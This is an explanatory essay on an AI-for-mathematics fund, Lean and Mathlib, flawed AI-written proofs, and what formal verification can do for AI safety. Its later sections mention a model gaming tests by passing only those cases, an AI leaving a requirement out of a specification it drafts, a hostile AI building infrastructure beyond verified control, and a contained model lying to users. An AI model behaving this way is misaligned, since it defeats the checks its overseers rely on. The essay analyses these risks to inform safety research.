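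The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 had much less independent checking. An unreleased model had written them, and about 45% came with Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14 others, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026). One of the withdrawn papers had used +1 where its own conventions required −1. Its argument relied on a theorem that applied only if a certain count was zero, and with the correct sign the count was not zero. The other two withdrawn papers used the same construction, and none of the three had Lean code.

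Lean code does not by itself show that a paper's main theorem is correct. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with code, and in about 38 of those cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet applied all four of his tests to many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect failures. The software for these tests is free, but people still need time to compare the statements.

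### Proofs that nobody reuses

Formal code can be correct but of little use to other mathematicians. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalizing an established theorem is worthwhile mainly if people can build on the result. Their example is a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in higher dimensions. In February 2026, the start-up Math Inc. used AI to finish the formalization before the original team. The team tried to clean up the company's code, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and started again, still with plenty of help from AI.

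Buzzard is continuing his Fermat project for similar reasons. Anthropic formalized a 1995 account of the proof, while he is formalizing a more modern one. He has also promised to add basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive guide to the proof, which he doubts Anthropic will do.

Avigad and his co-authors have a stake in the matter, since several of them work on Lean or Mathlib. They also credit the laboratories for results that other researchers did build on, such as OpenAI's on the unit distance problem in geometry and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function. They agree, too, that a formal proof can be valuable purely as a check. They call the written proof of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that the result was right.

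The objection that laboratories have made the fund redundant is therefore strong against grants that mainly produce a prover or a set of proofs. It is weaker against grants for shared definitions or for links between Lean and other mathematical software, because a huge proof that nobody reuses is not a substitute for either.

This could change if AI also takes over building libraries. Tau Ceti, launched in July 2026, is an early attempt. People decide what it covers, and AI systems write the mathematics and review it against published standards. If mathematicians come to trust that process, Mathlib's human reviewers will matter less. For now, the unchecked definitions behind Axiom's theorem are a reason for caution.

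### What the recent gifts added

The fund cannot take credit for most of Mathlib's value. Volunteers started the library in 2017, and its current version passed 20,000 contributions in January 2025, eight months before the fund announced its first grants. Taylor, a mathematician who formalizes his own papers, says he uses Lean mainly because of this existing work.

Lean itself had large donors before Alex Gerko. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million in 2021 for a centre focused on Lean. Simons Foundation International later gave $5 million to help establish the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that has developed Lean since 2023. In *Lean*, the software's creator Leonardo de Moura counts 20 engineers, 29 releases and more than 8,500 merged code changes. The organization plans to hand over to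 a permanent foundation and disband after five years, which would be in 2028.

Gerko's $10 million gift of July 2025 was meant to extend these tools. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the Lean FRO's $5 million is for making Lean easier to use through ordinary language. The other $5 million funds the Mathlib Initiative to broaden and deepen Mathlib's coverage.

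The Initiative's staff review contributions, but the volunteer maintainers keep the final say over the library. Renaissance Philanthropy hosts the Initiative and helps it with hiring, payroll and legal questions. In *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, Patrick Massot (2025) called such help "100% required", saying that nobody in the community was competent to do this work or willing to learn.

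The Initiative does not appear to have published targets for reviewing or figures on how much faster reviews have become, so it is hard to say how much it has achieved. In May 2026 it announced another project, Formal Frontier, which is still too new to judge.

AI has made the reviewers' job harder because it greatly reduces the work of writing a contribution but not of judging one. At 1,000 lines a day, one person would need 17,000 working days, or almost 70 years, to read Alpöge's original proof. Most code of this kind will probably never enter Mathlib, and the parts worth keeping will need substantial rewriting. The Lean community held a training camp for new reviewers in 2026, but adding reviewers alone cannot keep up with the amount of code AI writes.

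### Which companies pay

Some AI companies do pay for open tools. Harmonic, a start-up whose system Aristotle uses Lean to verify its answers, announced a gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. The gift is 6% of what Gerko gave the same organization.

In July 2026 Amazon made the largest single donation in the Lean FRO's history, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*. Amazon did not disclose the amount, but it presumably exceeds Gerko's $5 million. Amazon uses Lean to verify its own software and employs de Moura, who leads the Lean FRO. Its managers said they support an independent nonprofit because customers and regulators find a proof easier to trust when they can inspect the tools behind it, and because Lean becomes more useful to Amazon as outsiders add to it.

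In October 2026 the Lean FRO listed Amazon, Harmonic, Gerko and several foundations as supporters, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the companies behind the year's most famous proofs. The same page quotes DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, who calls Lean's capabilities "key in enabling the development of AlphaProof". The three companies may have helped in ways the list does not show, such as by paying staff who contribute code.

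OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting mathematics through the $15 million effort led by the Simons Foundation. OpenAI will provide models and computing power on top of its $5 million. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing power and access to Claude as well as cash, 凤凰网 reported, so the cash portion could be much smaller. The foundation will award the support through a proposal process. The uses listed by EconoTimes include workshops, conferences and developing standards for reviewing AI-assisted results, but not maintaining Lean or Mathlib.

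That makes the effort useful mainly for coping with what the laboratories produce. Some mathematicians resent having to do so. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the Association for Human Mathematics said in Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem* (2026).

XTX, which is also paying for Buzzard's new Langlands Lab at Imperial College London, may not be entirely independent of the AI laboratories. A *Financial News* headline on XTX Markets' news page describes the firm as "striking gold with Anthropic", which suggests a profitable investment. If XTX still holds a stake, it could recover a little of its spending on open tools when those tools make Anthropic more valuable.

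## What formal proof can and cannot do for AI safety

The AI for Math Fund is a mathematics programme, not an AI safety programme, but its organizers also hope it will make software more secure. Renaissance Philanthropy's first call for proposals asked for tools for the "synthesis of verifiable code", software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. In *Proof Positive* (April 2025), the organization's chief executive, Kalil, argued more broadly that AI proof tools could help developers write "hack-proof code", protect financial transactions and find faults in encryption before attackers do. He also expected safer self-driving cars and aviation controls.

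These claims are about ordinary software and engineering. Kalil did not argue that proofs could keep a powerful AI system under human control, but other researchers have, and the tools they would need overlap with those the fund pays for.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Developers mostly check AI systems by testing them, and a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to try. A proof can cover every situation that fits its assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to supply evidence this strong. The approach has three parts:

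- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already gone further, arguing that provable safety is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Under their plan, people would demand a safety proof with each action the AI recommends and reject any action whose proof failed, without needing to understand how the AI works.

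Formal proofs are attractive because nobody has to trust whoever wrote them. Mathematicians could accept a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from Claude without trusting Claude. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) applied the same reasoning to code written by AI.

### A valid proof about the wrong machine

A small example shows the power of this approach and its main weakness. Suppose x is a room's temperature minus its target, in degrees, and a controller chooses a heating or cooling adjustment u between −1 and 1. The world model is x′ = 0.5x + u, where x′ is the value of x one step later. The specification requires x to stay between −2 and 2.

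The proof is short. If x is within 2 of zero, then 0.5x is within 1 of zero. Adding u, which is also within 1 of zero, gives a result within 2 of zero. The same argument applies at every later step, so the temperature never leaves the permitted range. The proof works for any u between −1 and 1, so the controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as a simple device blocks settings outside those limits.

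Now suppose the true coefficient is 0.6. If x is 2 and the controller chooses u = 1, the next value is 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2, which is outside the range. If the controller keeps choosing 1, x rises towards 2.5. The proof is still valid, but its model doesn't match the real room, and no proof checker could detect that mistake.

Engineers can allow for some errors of this kind. If they suspect the coefficient could be anything from 0 to 0.6, they can limit u to between −0.8 and 0.8. The proof then works for the whole range because 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 = 2. They can also compare the model's predictions with the thermometer's readings and raise an alarm when the two disagree. But if someone opens a window that the equation leaves out, the alarm may come only after the room is too cold.

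### Harms that nobody can specify

Writing an adequate world model for the most serious AI threats may be impossible in the near term. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues this using the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The rover's engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

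Proving safety is harder in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped for DNA synthesis machines that provably could not make dangerous material. Dickson replies that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person means simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that level of detail would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

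One reply is that Dickson's objection applies to a much stronger proposal than the real one. A machine that provably refuses to make listed pathogens needs a list and a reliable way to compare sequences, not a simulated human. That seems right, but the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Some social harms are difficult even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a specification that forbids misinformation would have to describe how people will use and interpret each image.

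In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific criticisms but not with the conclusion. He argued that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He also described a narrower goal of protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware from attacks by AI.

Another commenter pointed out that protecting a program from outside interference is much easier than preventing it from doing harm in the world. A proof can rule out a program's own memory errors. It is far harder to prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet, because the proof would need a model of every such server.

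A third objection was that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure beyond the reach of the verified one. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge and said that his long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. Persuading every government and company to adopt it would be a political problem that formal proof can't solve.

### Large neural networks

Proving things about a large neural network directly is also difficult. Many networks contain units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An exact proof may have to consider both cases for each unit. With 300 units, that makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification software can rule out most combinations without checking them one by one, but large language models have far more than 300 units. They also lack a specification, since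 nobody has a mathematical definition of an honest or harmless answer.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that such limits are fundamental. He shows that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is weaker evidence against verification than it sounds, because software regularly solves large practical cases of another NP-complete problem, Boolean satisfiability, which Meka and Kothari are studying with a grant from the fund.

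For control systems, a partial answer is to look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. In the room example, if the controller does nothing, the distance from the target temperature halves at each step. That distance is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps shrinking, which guarantees that the system settles down. AI can search for Lyapunov functions for systems too complicated to analyse by hand. But the method needs equations for the system, and nobody has equations for how a chatbot's advice will affect its users.

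### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. At first it aimed to show that AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

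ARIA has since changed course because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper became less likely, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized AI systems to building an open-source toolkit for formal proofs and models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he would probably have funded none of the teams applying to train those systems, because he expected many of the intended abilities to arrive soon anyway.

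The programme now concentrates its demonstrations on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects share £22 million, with aims that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. An earlier DARPA programme is a good precedent. It tested formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, on real vehicles, one of which was a helicopter that could carry people. The components withstood sustained attacks by a team of experts.

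ARIA says its belief in the original vision is unchanged, and its reasons for the pivot do not imply that the vision is technically impossible. But the programme now funds work much closer to Kalil's secure software than to Tegmark and Omohundro's controlled superintelligence. Ammann leaves open how much the work depends on AI systems already being reliable. A checker can reject an invalid proof from an untrustworthy AI, but if the AI also drafts the specification, it could leave out an important requirement and the proof would still pass.

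### Security proofs for 123 libraries

The narrower claim about software now has good evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). By comparison, verifying the seL4 microkernel alone took about 20 person-years. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The proofs are in Rocq, so they probably drew little on Mathlib, the Lean library that many of the fund's grants build on.

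The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. To get around the shortage of specifications, the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input could make the test fail. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that this work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can sometimes exploit, in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

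Each proof guarantees that one compiled test program will finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

The guarantee has several limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where tests enter the libraries, and the guarantee excludes any code those tests never reach. The test programs run on a single thread, so the proofs do not cover errors caused by threads interfering with one another. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, while most laptops and servers use other kinds of chip. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a machine-checked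 proof for a complete program on x86, a much more common design that is harder to model.

A program can also finish normally and give the wrong answer. An XML reader that returned an empty document for every file would meet this specification. Claude proved a stronger result about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, showing that it follows the published standard for the format. That was possible because engineers had written the standard long before.

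A program that has been proved correct can still fail if the software it runs on has a bug. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a different version of zlib, whose compression code had been proved correct in Lean. The fuzzing uncovered a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run. Proofs about compiled machine code, like those from Anthropic and Leip's team, reduce this risk because they cover more of what the processor executes.

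*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty moves to specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but Dickson made a similar one in 2024. He expected AI to help with proving theorems but doubted that it would help much with modelling the world.

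Secure software still matters for AI safety, since AI agents can attack computers and developers rely on software to contain them. But a language model running inside a perfectly verified container could still lie to its user. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic supports using AI to write verified software but says it's no substitute for work on AI safety.

### Does the fund also make AI more capable?

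The fund could also add to the risks from AI. When it launched, Kalil named better AI reasoning as a possible benefit, but better reasoning can help with harmful tasks as well as useful ones. Because grantees must publish their data, any laboratory can train on it, including one with careless safety practices.

ARIA's toolkit may have the same effect. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said AI companies were eager for hard new training tasks and could use the toolkit to improve their models' formal reasoning. He also saw a safety benefit. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write code that passes only those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case. The model could still exploit a specification that was too weak.

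Commenters on Renaissance Philanthropy's launch announcement disagreed about whether the safety benefits of AI for mathematics outweigh its risks. One doubted that anyone should want to advance it and asked whether it might speed up automated AI research. Another thought it plausibly would, but that programming ability was a bigger factor in that speedup and that mathematics was essential to guaranteed safe AI. A sceptic answered that guaranteed safe AI was too speculative to justify the risk, and that researchers could develop safety guarantees first and add more capable AI when it arrived.

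The fund's contribution to AI capabilities is probably small. Buzzard's dataset, for example, is tiny compared with the collection of formal problems that DeepMind generated to train AlphaProof. But if the laboratories would have reached the same capabilities without the fund, the fund also deserves little credit for any safety benefits of those capabilities.

### The cryptography findings

AI's mathematical ability has already created a security problem. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the U.S. government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

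The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so verifying the software would not have removed them. A security proof in cryptography typically shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. If the problem turns out to be easier, the proof remains valid but the system is no longer secure. The mistake is in an assumption, as with the coefficient in the room example.

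Kalil had hoped that AI would help find such faults before attackers did, and that may be what happened here. The companies reported the weaknesses to the U.S. government and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. They argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses early, but finding them early helps the public only if everyone else can replace the vulnerable systems in time.

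The statement does not mention proof assistants, so it is not evidence that tools like the fund's contributed to the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to what they found and are not publishing their methods. The fund requires open release, which would put a grantee who made a similar discovery in a difficult position.
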